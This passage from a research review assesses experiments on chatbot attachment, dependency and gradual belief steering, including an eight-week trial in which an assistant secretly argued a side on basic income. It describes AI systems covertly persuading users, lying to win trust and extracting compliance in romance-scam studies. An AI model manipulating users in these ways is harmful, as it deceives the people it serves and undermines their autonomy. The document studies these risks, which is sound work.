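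The researchers borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting more of it. They fitted a line to each participant's ratings over the month and found that 23% had rising separation distress but falling enjoyment, which they describe as a signal of dependency forming. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

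"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Participants counted as showing it if their distress trended up and their enjoyment trended down, however slightly. Distress rose on average in every group, mostly because the trial was ending, while enjoyment fell with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones. The pattern would therefore be more common with warm versions even if nobody had developed anything like an addiction. The trial also found no discernible effect of warmth on participants' emotional or social health.

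For some forms of attachment, what people talked about mattered more than the model's manner. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal matters and half to discuss UK policy. Those who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, while the effect of warmth was 2.7 points. The gap between the two groups grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts also grew, from 4 points to 9. Part of the reliance gap may come from the questions, which asked whether people had wanted to discuss problems with the AI or had acted on its advice, since people who discussed policy had less occasion to do either.

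### Familiarity and memory

The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues found that chatbots with a memory of their users did not form closer relationships with them than a chatbot without one. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's character, habits and life events. The third group's chatbot had no information about the person at the start of each session.

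Ratings of closeness rose by about 0.6 points from the first day to the last, on a scale where the average rating was about 4.2. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and of the conversations' depth and intimacy, also rose at much the same rate in all three groups. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat, so people were not simply giving higher marks to everything as they got used to the questions.

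When the researchers counted disclosures in the messages themselves, they found that these increased faster in the group whose chatbot had memory, although people in that group did not report more intimate conversations than the others. They may have revealed more without noticing. This result was exploratory, and the difference in the average number of disclosures (3.3 against 3.0) just missed statistical significance. Disclosure matters for manipulation because a chatbot can use what people reveal whether or not they feel close to it.

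After the first session, both personalised groups also reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people resist a chatbot that seems to know them before any rapport exists. That can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalise replies, which differed from the ordinary chatbot's instructions, may have made its manner less welcome. Reported willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire.

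Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had a memory, which made little difference over a full month. Participants noticed the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100 when the chatbot had one and 33 when it did not. But memory moved their view of the AI only 3 points along a scale from "tool" to "friend", while warmth moved it more than 14. Among versions without memory, the warm ones seemed to participants to remember more. A friendly manner may create much of the impression of being known that designers hope to create by storing facts about users.

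Closeness rose over the five days of one trial and fell over the four weeks of the other. In the longer trial, people's sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it declined by 1.7 points a week. But Kirk and colleagues first asked about this at the end of the first week, when the shorter trial stopped. Both results could be right if closeness rises for several days and then declines. This is only a guess, because the trials used different models, subjects and questions, but researchers could easily check it by asking about closeness every day for a month.

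### Turning to the chatbot instead of other people

A chatbot that becomes someone's main confidant has less competition for influence over them. After five days in Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. The researchers report that participants had become less comfortable asking people, except in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. They suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal data feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Overall, participants also became more accepting of people seeking care or friendship from a chatbot, or sharing intimate information with it.

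The evidence from a longer trial is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

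Fang and colleagues reported effects of the assigned conditions in the first version of their paper, but their updated analysis found no significant effects. With about 327 people assigned to each type of conversation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD between any two types, before any adjustment for people's first answers. It could easily have missed a difference as small as the 0.06 SD gap in emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found between people who discussed personal matters and those who discussed policy. That gap seems to have opened because the policy group improved, not because the personal group got worse.

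People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in, and those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it tended to be more dependent on it. This could mean that heavy use makes people lonely, or that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how people would have changed over the same month without a chatbot.

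*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a second analysis of the same 28-day trial, with the same 981 people and 300,000 messages, and not a replication. The new outcome is whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one answer. The share who picked a chatbot rose from 25% to 32% over the month, while the share who picked a person fell from 82% to 77%.

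The increase occurred only where conversations could become personal:

| Assigned conversations | Chose a chatbot at the start | Chose a chatbot after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Shi and colleagues attribute this to the conditions people were randomly assigned, and they may well be right. But random assignment should produce groups with similar initial preferences, and the first column shows a wide spread. If the three groups were of equal size, a spread this wide would arise by chance less than once in 200 trials. The most likely cause is the loss of participants. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, partly because the researchers excluded people who used the chatbot too little. If people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to drop out of the personal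 group than the impersonal one, those who stayed in the personal group would have favoured AI more from the outset. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, which helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments with better control. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The change occurred whether or not people had initially wanted an AI. So a single conversation can shift a stated preference, at least for a few minutes, and the weeks of contact in the longer trial may not have been necessary. None of these measures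 shows whom people actually turned to.

### What people bring to the relationship

The same short experiments show why results from chatbots assigned to people may not apply to chatbots people choose. Participants rated the AI's support above a stranger's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI in the first place. When a language model scored the transcripts for empathy, the AI's scores did not differ between participants who had wanted this and those who had not. A trial that assigns chatbots to the general public will include many people who would never have sought one out, so it may understate how attached willing users become.

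For *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues recruited 110 people who already used Character.AI or Replika, a service that offers artificial friends and partners. Participants talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no invented personality. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with short instructions to act as a companion and a record of the person's earlier sessions. Participants at first saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their ratings of it began to resemble those they had given their companions before the study.

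This suggests that people who are used to AI companions can start to treat a generic assistant similarly after very little contact. How someone felt about their own companion also strongly predicted how they felt about the new chatbot, so part of the relationship seems to come from the user's expectations and habits. If so, a manipulative chatbot might not need to build a bond from nothing with someone who has already formed one with another AI.

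The study can't establish this by itself. It had no comparison group of people without companions, whose ratings of the chatbot might have risen just as quickly. Participants answered the same long questionnaire each time, which may have made their answers more alike. By the fourth week, 84 of the 110 remained, and people who found the chatbot least like a companion had the least reason to stay. Participants rated their own companions only before the study began, so nobody knows whether those relationships changed during it.

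### From attachment to compliance

These trials show that people become attached to chatbots, that a chatbot's manner affects how attached they become, and that some of the effects take more than one session to appear. They provide much less evidence on whether a chatbot can use that attachment to get people to do what it asks, since a person could be sad to lose a chatbot and still refuse its requests.

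People can also comply without any attachment. In the donation test by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants had only one conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to rely on information about how much good a donation would do. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher than with professional canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. A high rate of compliance after a month of contact would therefore not show that the relationship had caused it, because the model might have done as well with strangers.

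Researchers also cannot safely infer what people will do from what they say about their feelings or opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones and found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompts that had the model supply information about the issue were relatively good at changing opinions but no better than others at changing behaviour. These results concern political views rather than affection for a chatbot, but if a change of opinion about a cause does not predict whether people will act for it, their rating of closeness to a chatbot seems an even less reliable guide to their behaviour.

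Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring compliance, with a task at the end of their five-day study. Participants judged a chatbot's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Some of the suggestions were impossible. People whose chatbot had memory accepted no more of the impossible ideas than other participants did. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that doesn't indicate poor judgement. Because nobody did the task on the first day, the result cannot show whether growing closeness over the week had made people in all three groups less critical.

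The most direct evidence comes from research on romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks winning someone's affection before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared AI and human conversation partners over seven days with 22 participants. When the AI made a request, 46% complied, while 18% did when a human made one.

That gap of 28 percentage points amounts to six people at most. Even if all 22 participants counted towards both percentages, the AI's true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 68%, and the human's from 5% to 40%. With two separate groups, researchers would need about 40 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large. The study is reasonable evidence that an AI can get some people to comply after talking to them for a week, but it is too small to show reliably how much better the AI was than a human. It also didn't compare a week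 of contact with a single day, so it doesn't show how many people would have agreed straight away.

To test whether attachment makes users more likely to comply, researchers could randomly assign them to versions of a model that do more or less relationship-building, then have every version make the same request at several points over the month. If attachment matters, users should comply more often with the versions that produce more attachment, and the gap should grow as attachment grows. Making the request to another group in their first conversation would show how often users comply without a relationship.

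Kirk and colleagues have already collected much of this data. Every week, their participants talked with the model about a moral dilemma, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they were willing to continue with the study. The researchers reserved the results for a separate paper. If a fifth of the people with cold versions donate, comparing about 800 of them with about 800 people with warm versions could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in a single week. The warm versions were also more flattering, so a difference would not prove that attachment was responsible. For further evidence, researchers could check whether donations rose mainly among the people whose attachment grew most.

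## What have experiments found about gradual steering of beliefs?

Researchers have studied attachment much more than gradual steering, in which a chatbot moves someone's beliefs in a chosen direction by small steps over many sessions. The best evidence on steering comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a company could quietly turn its chatbot into an advocate. They had in mind a real case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were obvious, so the researchers tested something subtler.

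### An assistant with a private goal

The participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a custom-built assistant much like ChatGPT on their own computers and phones. They could import a file of instructions and preferences from the chatbot they already used. For the first four weeks, before any steering, they used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

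The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. If they had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

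The assistant had a hidden instruction to explain what a basic income is and add one or two sentences for or against it when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave the subject alone if no natural opening came up. A second model checked for mentions that seemed forced and deleted them if they came in a reply's closing paragraph.

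Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the assistant a good chance of shifting people's views. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many voters have no firm opinion, and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a clearer motive to promote it than to take sides on abortion, because some people in the industry see it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

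### A small effect and its upper limit

Even so, the steered assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, or roughly two of the 65 or so that each person had. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had, so they added the economics story and suggested topics. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

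The assistant could argue more naturally for a basic income than against it. People the assistant was steering towards the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned a basic income, compared with 1.8 for people it was steering away. The assistant also tended to concede the policy's benefits before arguing against it.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The researchers measured attitudes with three questions about basic income. For the "vote", support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a vote in favour.

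| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rated as trying to persuade | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Rated as biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

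The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues registered in advance, but on a two-sided test it would fall right at the usual threshold.

The result is more informative as an upper limit on the effect. With a standard error of 0.018, the experiment could reliably detect effects down to about 0.05 SD, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.069 SD. This instruction is therefore unlikely to have moved the average person on this issue by more than about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. A shift of that size would be only a fifth of what one open conversation achieved.

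An average can hide large effects on a few people, though. If the assistant had moved one person in twenty by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would have been 0.05 SD, well inside the interval. The researchers compared several groups. People who trusted the platform before the steering began moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for those who didn't, but a gap that size could easily be chance. Comparisons like this would also miss a susceptible minority whose members had little else in common.

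### Receiving an argument and accepting it

Velez and colleagues explain their result with the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which are necessary for persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that research on AI persuasion covered only acceptance, because researchers paid people to read or hear the messages. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they also judged that ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

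A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention. Its difficulty is finding an occasion to raise the subject, and the eight-week experiment shows how much this matters. The complier effect, on the 51% of people who heard a clear argument because of their assignment, was 0.068 SD. If they had been as receptive as the people in the open conversation, the average effect for the whole group would have been about

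0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD.

The actual effect was 0.034 SD. The scarcity of openings therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five arose because people who received the argument barely changed their views.

One likely reason is that the assistant said so little about basic income. In conversations where it raised the subject, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, as the single-session studies suggest, a passing remark in a conversation about someone's budget is unlikely to persuade much.

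Timing may be another reason the covert remarks had less effect than the open conversation. Participants answered the final questions minutes after the open conversation, but a covert remark could have been weeks old. About a quarter of participants had a conversation that offered an opening for a covert remark within 24 hours of the final survey. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, it fell to 0.087 SD. This is consistent with a small nudge wearing off within days. But who fell into these groups depended on participants' own habits, and Velez and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as causal.

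Covert persuasion had a larger effect when the subject was certain to come up. In the social-media pilot, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen group, the assistant secretly argued that social media benefits mental health, which shifted their views by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version, five times the effect on basic income. The pilot's instruction gave the assistant much more freedom than the main experiment's, although the paper describes the two as equivalent. The assistant could argue for as long as the subject lasted, leave out any harms the user had not mentioned, and direct its web searches towards favourable evidence.

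The pilot's effect had fallen to 0.10 SD three weeks later. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and by the ninth week it was 0.03 SD and no longer detectable.

### Did the effect build up?

If small steps add up, the gap between the groups should widen from week to week. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign of this. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, and none was statistically significant.

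These surveys are good evidence against rapid growth, because no week's confidence interval reached much above 0.06 SD. But each weekly estimate had a standard error of about 0.02 SD, so a gradual rise from zero to the final 0.034 SD would have been too small to detect. Most people with the steered assistant had also heard nothing about basic income during the first five weeks, so for them no effect could have accumulated by then.

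The researchers also checked whether people who heard more arguments changed their attitudes more. A direct comparison would be misleading because people who often talk about the economy differ from those who don't. So the researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the experiment to the steered assistant to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger.

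Velez and colleagues conclude that a bigger dose did not produce a bigger effect. But the top third by dose had only about one more persuasive conversation than the bottom third. If every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved about 0.03 SD further, and the whole experiment could barely detect an effect that small. People who often talk about money may also have firmer opinions about a basic income, which would hide some of the effect of hearing more about it.

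The larger problem is that most participants received little or no persuasion, although the experiment lasted long enough to test whether persuasion accumulates. Fewer than half of the people with the steered assistant ever heard it clearly argue its side, and those who did heard it in fewer than three conversations on average.

### What users noticed

People with the steered assistant were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and that it was trying to persuade them, with differences of about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. But they reported trusting it as much as other participants did, and sent about as many messages. The message counts are weak evidence that they didn't mind the steering, since all participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

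These averages don't show whether a few users saw exactly what was happening or many vaguely suspected something. The first would be much worse for a company, because one user with screenshots could expose the whole effort.

People can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still be persuaded. Participants recognised the open chatbot as persuasive and biased far more often than the covert one, yet it moved them ten times as far. A company that argued openly would mainly lose goodwill. To estimate this loss, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to bring up basic income and generated a new reply to each under the open instruction. They scored both sets of replies with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and the covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher.

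### Two ways to read the result

Velez and colleagues argue that single-session studies probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use. The experiment ran in the months before the 2026 midterm elections, but only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the elections, 0.3% concerned immigration, and 0.04% concerned abortion. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would make the effort easier to detect. Outside auditors could also detect such an effort by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

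This argument is strong for one kind of threat, in which a company slips a line of political advocacy into its chatbot's instructions. An experiment with thousands of people using an assistant for their own purposes is much better evidence of what would happen in that case than a ten-minute chat in a survey.

As a test of a model's capability, the experiment measured only one restrained policy. The assistant was allowed one brief mention of the subject per conversation and was given no plan across sessions. It was not asked to lead conversations towards the subject, find out what a person cared about, keep track of which arguments had worked, or prepare in the first week for a request in the sixth.

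The researchers tested drafts of the wording on real opening messages and used an automated method to improve them. But they optimised for how often and how naturally the assistant raised basic income, and for balance between the two sides, not for how far it changed people's minds. Most participants also used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% ever chose the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5. In a test before the launch, a single conversation with DeepSeek had moved people by 0.56 SD, compared with 0.82 SD for Claude.

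Other researchers have restricted their models less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a model had a series of conversations of up to five minutes with each participant. The researchers told it to build rapport over the course of the experiment and allowed it to lie to get people to choose its answers. To test capability, researchers would need to give a model that much freedom for weeks rather than minutes, which raises the ethical problems of any experiment on real manipulation.

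The two readings are compatible. Velez and colleagues had a good reason to restrain their assistant, because covert persuasion has to go unnoticed. But they tested only one way of keeping it covert, and a more capable model might find others that persuade more effectively without being more obvious.

How often a chatbot gets an opening to steer someone's beliefs also depends on the subject. People seldom ask a chatbot about a basic income, but someone who discusses their marriage with one every evening gives it an opening each time, which it could use to turn them against their spouse.

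The researchers' own list of limitations cuts both ways:

| Probably made persuasion easier than in real life | Probably made it harder than a determined company could |
|---|---|
| An issue on which few people have firm views, with some support in both parties | An instruction written to avoid suspicion |
| Payment for at least ten conversations a week | No extra training to make the models more persuasive |
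| News stories and suggested topics that created openings | No use of biased sources |
| | Only four weeks of familiarity before the steering began |
| | Participants knew they might encounter persuasive information |

They had also planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This was a reasonable way to save money, but it means we don't know how long either effect lasted. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of a conversation's effect had gone within a month. If the open conversation's effect faded in the same way while the covert effect held steady, the open effect would have been about four times as large as the covert one by the end of October, rather than ten times. If the covert effect vanished first, the ratio would have been higher still.

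### Four weeks of debate without a direction

*Talk2AI* resembles a second test of gradual steering. Each participant had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. In each session, they wrote at least 50 words about their view and then debated it for ten exchanges. Afterwards, they rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

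The same team analysed the results in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), dividing each set of ratings into five bands and tracking how people moved between them. Participants tended to stay in the same band from one week to the next, and those who began highly convinced seldom became much less so. A typical rating changed by about 10 points out of 100 between sessions. People who trusted language models more reported larger changes of opinion.

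The title goes well beyond this evidence. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

The models also had no instruction to persuade anyone. Hidden text added to the participant's first message told the model to point out fallacies in it, and text added to later messages told it to be concise and never let the user change the subject. Someone who accepted the science of climate change would probably have talked to a model that criticised their reasoning but agreed with their conclusion. If that person was just as convinced a month later, this would not show that they had resisted persuasion, because the model had not tried to change their mind. The platform also encouraged participants to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure.

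The ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the study has no baseline and would miss any shift during that conversation. The question about changed opinions doesn't record the direction of the change. Carrillo and colleagues themselves recommend treating the answers as a sense of having been influenced rather than as a measure of lasting change. People who trust AI may simply be more willing to credit it with influencing them.

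The dataset includes only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered, because the researchers kept only participants who finished every conversation and questionnaire. People who will argue with a chatbot four weeks in a row may respond to it differently from those who give up. The transcripts are public and could help researchers study how debates with a model develop, but they can't be used to estimate how much the model caused beliefs to change.

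### Repeated persuasion on changing subjects

Repeated persuasion may affect how people reason as well as what they believe. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three rounds over a month. In each round, a chatbot argued for the correct answer, which improved their accuracy by 21% on average. They then judged new items by themselves. By the fourth week, their unassisted performance was 15.3% worse than at the start.

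Rani and colleagues think that people had come to depend on the chatbot. They may be right, but the experiment compared the same people at different times, so boredom could also explain the decline. Each round used new items, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot can wear down one belief by returning to it. If the decline is real, a chatbot could give honest answers for weeks and still leave its users less able to spot a dishonest one, and a survey of their opinions would not reveal the change.

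Evidence on how repeated slanted messages add up comes from outside conversational AI. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) showed undecided voters content that favoured one candidate on three platforms in succession. Epstein (2025) describes these as simulations of Google Search, Alexa and X, presented in random order. Compared with the start, the number of undecided voters choosing the favoured candidate was 42.4% higher after the first exposure, 56.5% higher after the second and 66.7% higher after the third.

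The effect, which the researchers call additive, grew with each exposure, but the second exposure added only a third as much as the first, and the third added even less. Some slowing is inevitable, since a voter who has already switched cannot switch again. The exposures were also too close together for people to forget much in between, whereas they would forget more between conversations weeks apart.

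## What can panels and logs of real users show?

The longest experiment on gradual steering lasted eight weeks, and its researchers paid all participants to keep chatting. Many people outside experiments have talked to the same chatbot for years, about whatever they like, and can stop whenever they want. Researchers can study them in four ways: by surveying the same users repeatedly, by analysing the conversation logs that companies hold, by asking users to donate their own logs, and by finding or running experiments within real use.

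| Source | Who can use it | What it costs | What privacy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Anyone who can recruit users | A few dollars per person per survey | Answers linked to the same person over time, with consent |
| Company logs | The company and any outsiders it invites | Computing, plus months of legal and privacy review | Outsiders may see only totals and summaries |
| Donated logs | Any research team | Finding donors and removing names | Full conversations, which may mention people who never agreed to take part |
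| Experiments within real use | Companies can change the product for some users. Outsiders can pay people to stop using it, or study an update | From very little for public posts to about $102 per person for a two-week break, including surveys | Public posts are open to anyone, but records from someone's account need their consent |

Surveys are cheap because researchers don't have to pay for the conversations. At $2 a survey, for example, questioning 1,000 people every month for a year would cost $24,000. But researchers also need logs to know what the chatbot said, and they can't rely on logs alone because these don't record what the user came to believe. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies own most of the long-term data, and that people typing freely may reveal more than they expected to when they agreed to share their data. They recommend asking participants for consent again as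 a study goes on.

### Why heavy users can do worse even if the chatbot is harmless

Researchers often analyse repeated surveys with a model of this form:

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b* × *y*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *c* × *x*(*i*, *t* − 1) + error.

Here *y*(*i*, *t*) is person *i*'s score at survey *t*, for example how low their mood is. The term *a*(*i*) is that person's usual level, which covers anything about them that doesn't change, such as a gloomy temperament. The number *b* is how much of the previous score carries over. The variable *x* is the hours of chatbot use reported in the previous survey, and *c* is the difference in later score associated with each extra hour, among people with the same usual level and previous score.

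Even though the use comes before the mood, *c* may not be the effect of the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone's mood. Two people are alike in every way until the start of March, when one person's closest friend moves abroad.

| | Friend stays | Friend moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness in March, out of 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Hours with the chatbot in March | 5 | 15 |
| Low mood in March, out of 100 | 40 | 40 |
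| Low mood in April, out of 100 | 40 | 45 |

Loneliness sends the second person to the chatbot straight away and lowers their mood a month later. A researcher who knows only the hours and the moods would calculate

*c* = (45 − 40)/(15 − 5) = 0.5 points per hour,

and might conclude that the chatbot makes people miserable. The term *a*(*i*) doesn't prevent this mistake, because the friend's departure is a change and not a fixed trait. Nor does the March mood score, because the person's mood hadn't yet fallen.

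If the survey had also asked about loneliness, the researcher could compare equally lonely people who used the chatbot different amounts, and *c* would fall to zero. But this works only for causes the survey asks about. In a short panel, each person answers only a few surveys, and the random errors in those answers also enter the estimate of that person's usual level, which biases both *b* and *c*.

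The influence can also run in both directions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that if someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, reports that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. We would expect this result if companions displace friends, but also if people turn to companions as their friendships fade. The same doubt applies to the link that Fang and colleagues found between voluntary use and worse outcomes.

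A long record from before people started using the chatbot would help, since it could show whether they were already getting worse. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses public posts for this. It covers 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and includes everything they posted for a year before and a year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. But people choose when to start using a companion, perhaps just after a breakup, and some may have used Replika for months before posting about it.

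### Taking the chatbot away

Random assignment avoids this problem, and researchers can use it even with people who already rely on chatbots, by paying some of them to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The comparison group took the one-day break so that both groups would have similar ideas about the study's purpose.

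Going without AI for two weeks rather than one day reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and increased in-person contact by 0.18 SD. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The longer break had no significant effect on people's emotional state.

Few of these people had used ChatGPT for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can displace human contact just by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. Most trials of relationship-building would not detect this, because they measure attachment.

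The loneliness result is fairly fragile. The researchers had planned to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found, and the p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Dropout was also uneven, at 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, probably because people could earn $80 for a two-week break but only $5.71 for a single day. An analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar estimates. But no adjustment can rule out that the extra $74 itself reduced loneliness, for example by paying for a few evenings out, or that people reported feeling better because they knew what they had given up and expected it to help.

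Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but hours of daily use made no difference. An effect that builds up over months or years would produce this pattern, and a trial that gives people a new chatbot would miss most of that effect. But early adopters may differ from other people in ways unrelated to how long they have used ChatGPT.

Researchers could use the same design to look for gradual steering by asking about beliefs that a chatbot might have influenced, but they would need a much larger sample. Suppose months of use had moved people by 0.1 SD on some issue, and 80% of any shift survives each week, the rate implied by the one-month follow-up of political persuasion. After two weeks without the chatbot, people would have lost about a third of the shift, or 0.036 SD. Detecting that loss would take about 4,400 people in each group, even with a correlation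 of 0.8 between their first and last answers. A break would not reveal influence that had become permanent.

### When a company changes the product

A company can create a kind of experiment by accident when it changes its product. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions, and many users felt that their partner had become someone else. The main problem with comparing heavy and light users is that loneliness can itself affect how much people use a companion. The Replika change avoids this problem because its timing didn't depend on how lonely users were.

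*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compares users' posts around this update with posts around another, called Ask Replika. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal and fell by 4 after the other update. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

11 − (−4) = 15 percentage points.

The subtraction cancels out anything that would have changed the mood of the posts equally on both occasions, such as the grumbling that follows any update. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the removal, the share of negative posts would have changed by the same amount both times. Researchers usually compare two groups of people over the same weeks, so that any news affects both groups. This study compared the same community at two different times, so its estimate of the removal's effect would include the effect of any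 hostile news story that appeared at the same time.

Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts, which implies that the total number of posts roughly tripled. Some of the increase may therefore come from unhappy users who seldom posted before, while contented users had no reason to write. The study is good evidence that some people were attached enough to suffer when their companion changed. A company that can cause this much distress has some power over its users, but the posts don't show whether it could use that power to change what they believe or buy.

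A gradual rollout would make a better test. If a company introduced a memory feature in one country six months before another, researchers could compare how attachment and beliefs changed in the two countries. They would need surveys from before the rollout, which is a good reason to keep a panel running even when no rollout is expected. The test would be better still if the company chose at random who got the feature first.

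### How often a chatbot gets an opening

Company logs can show how often people give a chatbot the chance to influence them on a particular subject, which experiments usually fix in advance. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Velez and colleagues date these conversations to 21–27 September and cite them as evidence that chances to influence people on politics are rare. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day. The table shows these alongside figures from the eight-week experiment's platform.

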